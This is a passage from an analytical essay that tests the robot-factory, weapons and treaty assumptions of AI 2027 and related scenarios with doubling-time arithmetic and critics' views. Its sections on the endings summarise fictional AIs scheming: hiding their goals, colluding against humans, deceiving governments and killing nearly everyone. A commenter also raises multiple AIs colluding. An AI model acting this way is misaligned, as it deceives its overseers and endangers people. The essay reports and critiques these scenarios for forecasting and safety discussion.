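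Wear could slow growth too. A commenter in the robot discussion points out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, against 45,000 for the average American driver, and would go through several engines and transmissions. Robots working those hours would have similar trouble. If the zones could double in size each year without breakdowns, but the average machine lasted three years, replacing worn-out machines would stretch the doubling time to almost two years. If the average machine lasted one year, the zones would shrink.

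### Filling the ocean by 2030

A one-year doubling time is too slow to fit the rest of the race ending, in which the robot economy fills the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. If output starts at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubles over the next year, the zones make about 17 million robots in 2029. The world makes several times that many cars and trucks every year without running out of land.

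Doubling times are much shorter elsewhere in the story. In the slowdown ending, going from 100,000 robots a month in February to a million in June would mean doubling about every five weeks. Even this calculation overstates the factories' February output, because OpenBrain is only starting to convert them then and hasn't made any robots there yet.

The table starts from a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and applies different doubling times throughout 2029.

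| Doubling time | Monthly output at the end of 2029 | Robots made during 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 million | 17 million |
| 7.6 months | 3 million | 22 million |
| 3 months | 16 million | 65 million |
| 5 weeks | over 1 billion | about 2 billion |
| 3.5 weeks | about 30 billion | about 35 billion |

The second row comes from the scenario's appendix, where AI Futures Project writes that economic growth in its story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32 times, within a few years. If today's economy doubles every 20 years, it would then double every 7.6 months.

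The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres. If filling "large parts of the ocean" means putting one robot on every 1,000 square metres of a tenth of that area, it would take 36 billion robots. To make them in 2029, the zones would have to double their output about every three and a half weeks. One robot per hectare would require a tenth as many, but because output grows exponentially, the doubling time would still have to be a little under five weeks.

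Solar panels and floating factories could cover much of that area with few robots among them, but they would also have to be manufactured. A million robots a month could transform an army long before anything fills the sea, so the mismatch matters less for military power than for the scenario's ending, in which the robot economy crowds people out.

### Buying and scrapping the human economy

AI Futures Project says the zones would double in less than a year because they can trade with everybody else. The effect of this trade would be "huge early on", when the robot economy is small, depends on shipments from outside, and has plenty of existing equipment to cannibalise. A zone can buy the trucks, steel or electric motors it needs. It can also buy whole factories, or take old machines apart for their materials.

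At 100 kilograms each, the 17 million robots in the one-year case would weigh 1.7 million tons, less than a thousandth of the steel the world makes each year. Raw materials would hardly limit the first million a month, though lithium for batteries would become scarce before steel. According to a suggestion reported in the robot discussion, a billion humanoids a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production. On that estimate, a million a month would need about 12 percent of current production, which is a lot to take from other buyers but probably possible in an emergency. Two billion a year would need twenty times current production.

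Trade could speed up the zones' growth, but only for a while. Suppose the zones can double in a year by themselves. If they also acquire one outside machine for every machine they build, they grow twice as fast and double in six months. Doubling every five weeks requires growing about ten times as fast, so they would need around nine outside machines for each one they build. That is conceivable in 2028, when the human economy is far larger than the zones. By the end of 2029, the zones would be making over a billion robots a month, and nobody else could supply nine times as much equipment.

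The AI Futures Project accepts that the benefit of drawing on the human economy fades, since a bigger robot economy needs more than the human economy can supply. But the scenario's growth is fastest in late 2029 and early 2030, just as this help is running out, so the robot economy would by then need a much shorter doubling time of its own.

In the appendix, AI Futures Project notes that some plants and insects double in weeks, and algae in hours, so it thinks a sophisticated enough robot economy might "eventually" double in a few weeks or less. It imagines an artificial, indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months, with other species turning it into useful products for floating factories. This would explain how the scenario's robot economy expands into the ocean, and it would make how many robots the old car plants produce almost irrelevant.

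Grass and algae show that the laws of physics allow very fast growth, but not that anyone could design an industrial version within two years of superintelligence. An industrial version would also have to make computer chips, which grass doesn't. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo treats biology as an upper limit. He expects people to do most of the work at first, followed by robots, then better robots, with the extreme doubling times only at the end.

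A commenter in the robot discussion makes a less exotic argument for fast doubling. The commenter calculates that self-reproducing robots about four times smaller than a person could double in number in five weeks, because small machines can usually carry out manufacturing steps faster. The estimate also assumes software as clever as a human machinist. If the estimate is right, the zones should make many small robots before they make large ones.

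### What critics say about the factories

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Alexander and Kokotajlo on the Dwarkesh Podcast, doubted the comparison with bombers because humanoid robots are much more complicated. Alexander replied that wartime factories were also much less sophisticated than today's car plants. That is a fair answer about factory equipment, but it doesn't address whether suppliers could make enough of the parts that cars don't have, such as precise actuators for fingers.

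Alexander called reaching a million robots a month within a year "an amazing scale up", guessing that Tesla makes about a quarter as many cars. Kokotajlo replied that this was only four times the output of a single company. Tesla made about 1.8 million cars in 2024, or 150,000 a month, so the multiple is closer to seven. Kokotajlo's point still has support, because the car industry as a whole routinely manufactures at this scale.

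Patel objected more broadly that new technology often depends on progress across the economy. If curing cancer requires simulating a cell on modern chips, a million superintelligences in the 1960s would first have had to develop decades' worth of chip manufacturing technology. Alexander answered that there may be several ways to reach a goal, and superintelligence would look for the one with the fewest bottlenecks. He also cited SpaceX, where Musk presses workers to speed up one part after another but has limited time, whereas superintelligence could assign a copy of itself to every part in the supply chain. Patel replied that SpaceX still needed two decades of experiments, many of which failed unexpectedly.

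Kokotajlo pointed out that Patel's objection is stronger against nanotechnology than against ordinary factory robots, whose parts already exist. He then asked when a robot economy could keep going without people, assuming superintelligence in early 2028 and a president eager to use it. Patel guessed about 2040, which Kokotajlo described as "ten years, basically, instead of one year."

That tenfold disagreement is about self-sufficiency, which is much harder than making a lot of robots. An AI planning to get rid of humanity needs machines that can mine, refine and repair everything without help, but a government that wants weapons can still rely on human miners and mechanics. Someone could therefore accept Patel's date and still expect a million robots a month by 2030.

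The same distinction helps clarify a debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could maintain and expand itself without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype of a fully capable humanoid robot to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired ones. If the zones started at *AI 2027*'s million robots a month and doubled that rate every year, they would have made 100 million by autumn 2031, less than four years after superintelligence.

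Lee's main evidence is Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches. He expected them to be everywhere soon, but six years later they weren't, even though the hardware worked. He suspects that repairs, engineering and thin profits held them back. Superintelligence could help with the engineering, and a government in an arms race wouldn't worry much about profit. Repairs are harder to dismiss, because a robot whose elbow motor fails every week still needs a mechanic and replacement motors.

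Lee also stresses unwritten knowledge, such as the settings that keep one particular machine in a Taiwanese chip factory working. Cotra replies that AI could train on such tasks or work them out by trial and error. In the first year of *AI 2027* the experienced workers are still there, so AI could also watch them and ask questions. Lee accepts that AI could run a society of willing people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do all the work. The zones rely on much the same arrangement, so this is probably the most believable part of the build-out.

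Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, asked how much regulation, lobbying and people's slowness to adopt technology would delay things. "Enormously," he replied. "That's why it takes a whole year." He thinks the estimate already includes the delays that remain when a government is determined, because it starts from wartime production. As a recent example, he cites Ukraine, which he guesses went from making a few hundred drones a year to several million in a few years. Drones are smaller and simpler than humanoid robots, but they are closer to what the Pentagon would want first.

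Special economic zones remove only some of these delays, because they can exempt a factory from planning rules but can't speed up a supplier in another country. Alexander expects the first robots to come from existing car factories in a normal city, probably around Detroit, with human workers. The zones would come next, on any spare land, though governments might declare small ones covering a few city blocks to help the early factories.

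AI 2027 assumes that trade will speed up the zones' early growth, but relying on trade could be a serious problem in an arms race with China. Robot motors use powerful magnets made from rare earths such as neodymium, and China is America's most important supplier of these magnets and produces most of the world's supply. In May 2025, soon after China restricted exports, a magnet shortage stopped work at a Ford plant in Chicago for about a week.

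## The weapons in AI 2027 and the deal that ends its arms race

America and China never go to war in *AI 2027*. Both countries build robots, drones and missiles in 2028, and in both endings their AI systems then negotiate a settlement. The weapons matter mainly for what each side could do if the talks failed.

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | America turns down China's offer of a pause | Talks fail, and China considers war |
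| Early 2028 | The two countries' AIs secretly agree to cooperate | America chooses to race; its first robot army appears in May |
| Mid-2028 | The AIs persuade both militaries to arm | The AIs strike a bargain in July |
| 2029 | Both sides are heavily armed, and a treaty ends the build-up | Robots become common in civilian life |
| 2030 | AI kills nearly everyone | A coup topples China's government |

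### Drones, missiles and a robot army

In the race ending, OpenBrain's Agent-5 warns American commanders about Chinese drones, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and about a nuclear first strike planned with AI. It promises weapons "capable of resisting whatever China can produce within a few months". The few months could be how long America will wait for its weapons or how long China has to build the ones they must resist. Either way, the commanders think they are short of time, so they put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces and the arms industry.

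AI Futures Project lists five things Agent-5 might provide, and calls the list very incomplete. Two are types of drone. Undersea drones would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once so that none could retaliate. Small attack drones would fly without a radio link, and spies could smuggle them close to bases and data centres. For the other three, Agent-5 itself would analyse intelligence, command forces, and run spies and hackers. America's intelligence agencies employ close to a million people to process the data they collect, and Agent-5 could study each piece more closely at a tiny fraction of the cost.

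By 2029 both countries also have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, new interceptors for long-range nuclear missiles, and new missiles that are harder to intercept.

Only the insect swarms and the interceptors really depend on mass production. AI Futures Project guesses that there might be "a few thousand" submarine hunters. Factories making a million robots a month would produce 3,000 robots in a little over two hours. An undersea drone that can follow a submarine for weeks is much harder to build than an average robot, but even if each took as much factory time as 100 robots, 3,000 of them would take nine days. China has about six submarines that carry nuclear missiles and America has 14, so either country could assign hundreds of drones to each enemy submarine. The hard part is finding the submarines and following them unnoticed,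 and more factories would help only a little. Intelligence and command need no new factories.

So if the designs worked, a leader in AI could have its most threatening weapons long before the robot economy was large. But commanders might not trust such weapons without years of testing.

In the slowdown ending, the robot army that appears in May 2028 is smaller than human armies but far more advanced. If the Pentagon received 250,000 robots a month, a quarter of the output forecast for mid-year, and all of them could fight, they would outnumber America's 1.3 million active-duty troops after about five months and China's two million after eight. The AIs make their deal in July, well before either point.

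These robots are also vulnerable to losing their connection. While they are online, large AIs in data centres can control them, which makes them smarter than people. Offline, they rely on smaller AIs in their own bodies, which are good enough for most simple jobs. Both sides in Ukraine routinely jam each other's drones, and an enemy facing this army would likewise try to cut its connections and destroy the data centres.

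### Racing while a rival can still attack

China tries to stop the race in both endings. In the race ending, it is three months behind by November 2027. Its leader understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and he is frightened that the AIs may be out of control. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

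In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has used up its lead by December 2027 because it went back to build a safer system. The two countries' AIs are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power, so China expects America to pull away. China wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if they don't. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. AI Futures Project thinks the technical means of checking compliance could work, but neither government is convinced and neither wants to be seen giving in, so they end up doing nothing.

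In February 2028, Safer-3, OpenBrain's newest system, gives the President three options. America could restrict its AI, but China would then use its own throughout its economy and army and gain an overwhelming advantage. America could race until it was strong enough to defeat China or bring down its government from within, but China might anticipate this and start a war, possibly a nuclear one. Or America could make a deal that gave each side most of what it wanted and left more time to handle the technology safely.

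The President chooses to race because he thinks that China may not fight and that, if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear.

This is a reckless bet, because a rival that expects to lose later has a strong reason to fight now. Suppose China's leaders think their government has a 40 percent chance of surviving a war in 2028, but only 10 percent in 2029. They would accept a good enough treaty instead, but only if they believed America would still honour it in 2029, when breaking it would carry little risk. The more decisive they expect America's lead to be, the harder this is to believe. Meanwhile, the robot army is still too small to deter an attack, so America has to rely on its existing nuclear weapons.

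China would also have options short of nuclear war. In the story, Taiwan makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips, so a blockade of the island could slow OpenBrain without an attack on American soil. Chinese hawks have been urging action against Taiwan since August 2027. America could also start the war, since by February 2028 its cyberattacks are slowing Chinese AI progress by 40 percent, and months earlier the White House had asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

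Nobody attacks in either ending. That is possible, since nuclear powers have survived many crises, but nothing in the President's plan ensures it. AI Futures Project doesn't recommend this course. *Plan A* calls instead for a deal on a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo favors such a deal partly because of the prospect that robot armies commanded by superintelligent AI would eventually hold the real hard power.

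### What the AIs bargain over

By early 2028 in the race ending, China's DeepCent-2 has worked out, from what it would do itself, that Agent-5 is secretly pursuing its own goals. The two AIs want different things, but they agree to support each other against humans. AI Futures Project doesn't say outright that the AIs' warnings to the generals are a ruse, but the arms race gets both AIs the factories and robots they want.

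In 2029 the governments agree to stop arming and to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves the two AIs that designed it. The following year it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

This ending is poor evidence about how much an AI lead can help a country. America is ahead throughout, but its AI and China's stop being enemies before most of the weapons are built, so the scenario never shows whether the lead would have won a war.

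In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches the American superintelligence, Safer-4, in July 2028. Safer-4 is loyal to its makers, but DeepCent-2 admits that it cares nothing for China and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In exchange for another few percent of those resources, DeepCent-2 will let America overthrow the Chinese government. The AIs also write a public treaty that appears to give both countries almost everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House about the entire arrangement, but Beijing learns only about the public treaty.

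Military strength can set the terms of a deal without a war because both sides can estimate how a war would go. Suppose America would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of everything at stake. On average, war would get America 64 percent of the original total and China 16 percent. Any peaceful split that gave America between 64 and 84 percent would be better for both than war. If America's chance of winning rose to 90 percent, the range would shift to between 72 and 92 percent.

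Governments often fail to reach such deals because each side can bluff about its strength now and break its promises later. AI Futures Project suggests a way to guard against broken promises, in which the two AIs design a successor whose first priority is to enforce the treaty, along with chips that can run only that successor. Both countries then replace their old chips at the same pace. If one side broke the treaty when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure already enforcing the treaty, as well as all of its opponent's.

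The deal is a clever idea, but it depends on knowing what the new AI will do. In the race ending, international monitors watch America replace its chips, and the treaty is still a sham because no human can tell that Consensus-1 has the wrong goals.

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. Drones assist a bloodless coup, elections follow, and countries join a world government that America obviously controls. This is the closest either ending comes to a decisive military advantage, but it depends at least as much on DeepCent-2's betrayal of the Chinese government as on American strength. A loyal DeepCent-2 might still have had to accept a treaty that favoured America, but would have had no reason to betray its government.

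The lead does help explain the treachery, though. America could take several months to make its AI trustworthy because the government had forced five other American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which gave OpenBrain half the world's supply. China couldn't slow down without falling further behind, so it chose a safety method that was supposed to be quick but didn't work. On this account, a lead is most valuable for the time it gives a country to make sure the AI running its weapons is loyal. A leader that uses that time to build more weapons instead could end up like both governments in the race ending.

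### Buterin's objection

The best-known criticism of this part of the story is *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin expects AI to progress more slowly than the AI Futures Project does, but mostly leaves that aside. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI acquires godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's capabilities "stay in roughly the same place". Medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that a civilisation capable of this would also have much better defences.

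His main example is the biological attack in 2030. He estimates that better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, quick warnings to infected people by another factor of three, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission eighteenfold. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity, so the average would fall below one and an outbreak would die out. The factors are rough guesses, and a superintelligence could design something worse than measles. But the defences only need to make an attack likely to fail in part, since an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk it.

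He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. A superintelligence that finds software flaws helps attackers at first, but once every developer has one, they can fix the flaws before releasing their programs. People could also use AIs loyal to them to check what a more persuasive AI tells them. He admits that it would be hard to get these loyal AIs to everyone quickly, and suggests starting with politicians and officials.

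Buterin sets three conditions for the defences to work. Some local authorities must control their own physical security, the leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not have persuaded people that they don't need defences. He thinks policy can influence all three. If he is right, racing to put one country or company far ahead is dangerous, because the others would be too weak to resist if the leader's AI turned out to be hostile.

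Buterin's objection applies better to the rest of the world than to China. In *AI 2027*, China improves its defences and builds new weapons alongside America, and by 2029 the two sides have drones to hunt drones and interceptors to stop missiles. Neither side defeats the other, which is what he would predict when two powers both have superintelligence.

### How far Kokotajlo answers him

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, denies that there is a contradiction. Many wonderful technologies appear in 2028 and 2029, but he imagines OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs developing nearly all of them after buying, absorbing or crushing their competitors. Buterin expects the world's second-strongest AI to fit sensors and air filters in people's buildings, but in the race ending that AI is already working with the strongest one, and the two could sabotage any defence that threatened their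 plans.

This is a good answer for the race ending, although Kokotajlo acknowledges that the published story doesn't describe the mergers it depends on. He also points out that surviving a first strike isn't enough. If France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to beat an army of robots made in America and China. The American and Chinese economies together are about fifteen times the size of France's. If their robot economies doubled every year and France's started a year later, the ratio would grow to about thirty.

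He also concedes that real events would be messier than the story, perhaps "more like a messy war" than a clean strike, and that slower AI progress would leave more time to build defences. He shares Buterin's worry about assuming that a single dominant AI is the only way forward, and would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he thinks a defender whose trustworthy AI was six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could think of an attack that the weaker one had missed.

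Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disagrees with Kokotajlo in the comments. He argues that a defender who is six months late still has time if the physical infrastructure for a takeover takes several years to build. His case is stronger than Kokotajlo's if robot output doubles yearly, but weaker if it doubles monthly. Even with yearly doubling, a better idea could be decisive if carrying it out took only a few thousand drones.

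The researcher Lukas Finnveden raises a different problem for Buterin. Even if an army were split among AIs from several companies to avoid trusting just one, the AIs might join forces against humans and divide the spoils if all of them had goals their makers never intended. Davidson replies that people could offer one of the AIs a reward for exposing the rest. Finnveden supports trying this, but doubts that people would credibly offer enough.

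Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write a version of the story, running to about 2035, in which the hostile AIs fail to take over. A forum user responded with *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, which argues that the AI Futures Project may underestimate people's ability to coordinate and defend themselves.

Kokotajlo's reply doesn't settle what would happen if the second-strongest AI were loyal to its own country. China would then have a superintelligence looking for the submarine hunters, repairing software flaws and designing ways to get missiles past American interceptors. Buterin's objection is strongest in that case, which also matters most to a government hoping to use an AI lead to defeat a rival. But his defences would still take time to build, and slow factories could hurt the defender more than the attacker. An attacker needs enough drones for the targets it chooses, while a defender may have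 to put filters and sensors in millions of buildings.

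## A 2032 Takeoff Story, in which China wins by building more robots

In *AI 2027*, America leads throughout and China tries to catch up. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, by Romeo Dean, who helped write *AI 2027*, has two branches, and each country wins one. Both branches start from the same balance of robots, factories and chips. America wins if superintelligence comes soon after AI automates coding, and China wins if the gap is long enough for Chinese factories to multiply. Dean admits that he based the robot forecasts mostly on "vibes", but he gives enough numbers for others to check them.

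### 200 million robots before AGI

By Dean's count, China had about two million industrial robots in 2024, costing around $20,000 each. In the story, China has 200 million by early 2032, at $2,000 each, and makes another 100 million a year. Both countries have spent about $400 billion on robots since 2024, but America's cost $10,000 each, so it has only 40 million. About a tenth of the robots in each country are in homes, and the rest work in industry and construction.

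China's robots multiply a hundredfold in eight years, doubling about every 14 months. America starts with a tenth as many as China and ends with a fifth, so its robots multiply slightly faster. China's advantage in these years is its larger base and lower costs. Dean has since changed his estimate of the gap to between four and ten times.

He gives several reasons for the difference in costs and scale. In the late 2020s, China has about five times America's energy and talent, while America has five times China's capital and computing power. America is short of skilled construction and factory workers, and its gas-turbine makers keep underestimating demand. American builders can get only a few overpriced solar panels because Chinese companies control nearly all of some steps in making them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's current control over magnets, batteries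 and other robot inputs as a "chokehold". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that a command economy can more easily override worries about lost jobs.

One commenter on the story thinks energy matters much less than Dean supposes. An AI chip that costs $20,000 and draws a kilowatt would need about $500 of solar panels and $3,600 of batteries to run almost around the clock in Texas, so anyone who could afford the chips could afford to power them. Another commenter accepts these figures but says America often won't let people build power plants where they are needed. The calculation assumes that America can buy panels freely, which is reasonable in peacetime but not during a blockade.

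The robot prices look optimistic. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, while Western pilot models cost $90,000 to $100,000 to make. The present gap is therefore closer to threefold than fivefold. Most of Dean's robots needn't be humanoids. Even so, if costs fell by 20 percent with each doubling of production, as Todd suggests for humanoids, a hundredfold increase in production would only cut the cost of a $20,000 robot to about $4,500.

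Household robots spread even faster. The number in Chinese homes grows from roughly 100,000 in late 2029 to 20 million in early 2032, doubling every four months, all before AI can fully automate coding. Dean compares the robots of 2029 to Waymo's driverless taxis in 2025. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee uses Waymo to argue the opposite, that although its technology basically works, it still needs years to expand because building factories and winning approval take time.

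### How China wins

AI automates coding in January 2033. In the slow branch, superintelligence is then about 18 months away by default, and the next big advance is AI that learns on the job. Progress depends on data from AI at work, which favours a country with more robots and people for the AI to work with. China also has five times as many researchers, or about twice as much research ability after adjusting for quality.

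Robots also help China make chips, by building chip factories and working in them. In 2031 China's output of advanced chips, adjusted for quality, is half that of the Western supply chain. Its output of AI chips then doubles every year while Western output grows 1.6-fold, which closes the gap in three years. Chinese companies pay $500 for the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, while American companies pay $2,500, of which $1,500 is suppliers' profit. America spends two to three times as much as China but gets about half as much computing power.

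The two countries have been quietly sabotaging each other. In late 2034 America, expecting to lose, takes more risks and gets backdoors into Chinese data centres. China discovers them, strikes back through its spies in American AI companies, and blockades Taiwan, which cuts America's supply of new AI chips by 40 percent. In 2035 America attacks data centres inside China with smuggled drones and military robots. Some of the attacks succeed, but China still has superintelligence by June, with America four months behind.

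China's leaders then put the superintelligence in charge of nearly a billion robots. It finds new mining techniques and makes breakthroughs in materials and physics, and soon the numbers of robots and drones are doubling every month. By the end of the year, China has air defences that can stop intercontinental missiles. America has been threatening to strike, but it surrenders when it sees the defences. Dean summarises this as a war of drones and robots, though in the story the two countries never get beyond sabotage, raids and a blockade.

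The conversion takes about six months from superintelligence, half as long as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. China can do it so quickly because it already has a huge robot industry, built up over a decade, so it doesn't start by retooling car factories. From early 2032 to late 2035, its number of robots grows about fivefold, doubling roughly every 18 months.

The jump from 18 months to one month is much harder to justify, and Dean supports it only with the list of breakthroughs. Doubling every month for six months would turn a billion robots into 64 billion. At 100 kilograms each, they would weigh 6.4 billion tons, more than three times the world's current annual steel output. China might not need all six doublings to build a missile shield, but it would still have to design, test and install it across the country in half a year.

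A commenter argues that Dean exaggerates what an industrial lead can do. However many interceptors China builds, America could hide a nuclear bomb in a shipping container and dock it near Beijing, or threaten to use biological weapons. China would need a defence against every such threat, because America would need only one to work. The commenter cites North Korea as a precedent. In 1994 America was vastly stronger but didn't invade to stop the North's nuclear programme, because North Korean artillery could have destroyed Seoul. That gave North Korea enough time to get the bomb.

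This is a serious problem for the ending, because America has to hold out for only four months to get its own superintelligence. In the story, China sabotages American training runs to prevent that, but the commenter thinks the same threats could also limit sabotage. Those threats would have to be credible, and a government may hesitate to start a nuclear or biological war over a hacked data centre. Dean doesn't explain why America's leaders would trust their estimate of an untested shield enough to surrender.

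### The condition that changes the winner

In the fast branch, the leading American company uses its automated coders for research, with computing power equal to 100 million H100s. By April 2033 they have invented algorithms that need about a thousandth as much data to learn. The company pauses for two months to work out how to make the next AI love humans, and still has superintelligence by the end of the summer. Chinese spies can get the code for the automated coders, but China can't quickly repeat the training, which took more than six months and vast amounts of user data. America wins, but the AI's values later drift and humans lose control of it.

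China has five times as many robots as America in this branch too, but only about eight months to use them. If its robots double every 18 months, their number grows less than 1.4-fold in that time. In the slow branch, about 29 months pass between automated coding and superintelligence, partly because of sabotage, which is long enough for China's robots to triple. The winner therefore depends on how long America's software advantage lasts compared with how long Chinese factories take to multiply.

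*Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project's defence of the American lead in *AI 2027*, also argues that China's prospects depend on when the intelligence explosion comes. It estimates that America had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 percent, and it doesn't think China's larger supply of talent can make up for this. By its estimate, even a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25-fold without more computing power. But it accepts that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, when China might have its own advanced chips and would benefit more from its plentiful energy.

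Dean's fast branch suggests that the late arrival of automated coding isn't enough to put China ahead. AI automates coding in 2033 in both branches, but America wins the fast one because superintelligence arrives before China has caught up in chips.

### More factories against faster growth

Suppose country A starts with three times as many factories as country B, but B has better AI and a shorter doubling time. If the doubling times are T_A and T_B, B catches up when

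3 × 2^(t/T_A) = 2^(t/T_B), which gives t = log₂3 ÷ (1/T_B − 1/T_A).

If A starts with three times as many factories as B and doubles them every 12 months, while B doubles its own every six, B catches up after about 19 months (12 × log₂3). Each then has nine times as many factories as B began with. A's doubling time is 12 months throughout the table.

| B's doubling time | Time for B to catch up | Position after six months |
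|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 57 months | A has 2.7 times as many factories |
| 6 months | 19 months | A has 2.1 times as many |
| 3 months | 6.3 months | A is barely ahead |
| 1 month | 1.7 months | B has 15 times as many |

The last column matters if B's advantage in AI lasts only six months. Once A has equally good AI and both grow at the same rate, the ratio stops changing. B could double its factories twice as fast as A for those six months and still permanently have fewer than half as many factories as A.

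With Dean's fivefold gap and a four-month lead, America would have to double its factories about every month and a half to catch up with a China that doubled yearly. At the end of the story, China doubles even faster than that. A country that doubles monthly for four months gains nearly thirteenfold on a rival that doubles yearly. That gain would take China from five times as many robots as America to more than 60 times as many. If America had reached superintelligence four months earlier instead, the same gain would have taken it from a fifth as many robots as China to two and a half times as many.

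So in Dean's story, China's robots matter most before superintelligence, when they help it get more data and chips.

If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a head start could widen by itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant. Output becomes infinite at time 1/(kY₀), though this can't happen in a real economy. A country that starts with three times the output of another reaches that point in a third of the time, when the smaller country's output has grown by only 50%.

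The formula leaves out trade and copying. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single large economy, and a country that is behind can buy the leader's robots and take them apart to copy them. But copying takes time, so it helps less if the leader's designs go out of date every few months. Forethought thinks a China that led in AI might produce more than half the world's output, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out, which is close to what happens in Dean's slow branch.

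### China's chip problem

The slow branch depends on China learning unusually quickly how to make advanced chips. Chipmakers print circuits with lithography machines, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In the story, China can mass-produce chips with its own older-style machines by late 2027 and with its own EUV machines by early 2031. Dean expects China to move faster than ASML did because it can copy a proven design, hire ASML's former employees and spend heavily. ASML spent about $30 billion on research from 2000 to 2024, while two Chinese projects each spend more than $10 billion a year.

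AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* suggests much later dates, in the mid-2030s for the older DUV machines and the late 2030s for EUV. One of its methods matches a Chinese EUV prototype from 2025 to the machines ASML was demonstrating in 2006 or 2008. Chipmakers began using ASML's machines to produce 5-nanometre chips commercially in 2020, so at the same pace China would reach that point between 2037 and 2039. These dates are starting points, and AI Futures Project accepts that spying, state money and help from AI could bring them forward. Dean now puts his story's dates at about his 30th percentile, so he thinks they are probably too early.

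If China gets EUV in 2038 and AI automates coding in 2033, China is unlikely to overtake America in chips in 2034. It might still have far more robots. However, MERICS's *Embodied AI* reports that China's humanoid industry depends on Nvidia's chips and software, so a chip shortage could hold back the robots too.

### A slower build-up in A History of the Future

Rudolf Laine's scenario *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* reverses Dean's assumption about who benefits from robots. China loses its lead in industrial robots because America's robotics boom comes slightly earlier. In 2034 the Chinese government tells citizens to accept stagnant living standards while it invests in robots, but neither country defeats the other.

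In Laine's scenario, AI is superhuman at coding and AI research in 2028, but factories don't ship 40 million humanoid robots a year until 2033. Raw materials, energy, land and regulation limit production, and robots still need large amounts of real-world data to learn to move well. Around 2031, robot-making capacity is doubling every six months. Robots do the work of a billion people by 2035, 3 billion by 2036 and 4.5 trillion by 2040, as the doubling time for robot labor shrinks from nearly eight months to about four. This industrial explosion starts years after AI has overtaken people in many kinds of intellectual work.

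Weapons also take years in Laine's story. AI designs a working defence against intercontinental missiles around 2030, and America has it fully running by 2034, along with hundreds of millions of small drones and millions of robot soldiers. In Dean's story, China gets its missile shield within about six months of superintelligence. Laine's two powers come closest to war in 2037, when they launch weapons at each other's uninhabited factories on Mars. Their AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system before any of the weapons arrive.

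One commenter finds this too slow and expects a robot economy to be growing as fast as grass within a year or two. The commenter notes that Laine's factories are on course to cover Mars by 2055. Starting from one square mile, that would take about 25 doublings, or roughly one a year, which the commenter thinks factories only slightly better than today's could manage. Laine replies that AI keeps getting smarter after 2028 but still has to run expensive experiments, and that by then a lack of intelligence no longer holds most things up.

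## AI 2040: Plan A and its treaty limits on robot production

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, America and China agree to limit robot production, whereas in Dean's and Laine's stories each country builds as many robots as it can. AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the two governments act, and recommends a deal that would delay it until 2040. Robots still multiply quickly under this deal. America's limit for 2032 is 80 million robots, twice as many as Dean expects the country to have at the start of that year.

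### How the deal works

In the story, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and by 2030 both countries have the equipment to enforce a treaty. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and move existing ones to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. AI companies publish their research but keep their trained models private. AI improves under an agreed ceiling until about 2035, when it matches top human experts at almost every task. Both countries then hold it at that level and use it to work out how to make its successors trustworthy. The plan allows about five years with AGI but no superintelligence, compared with five months in *AI 2027*.

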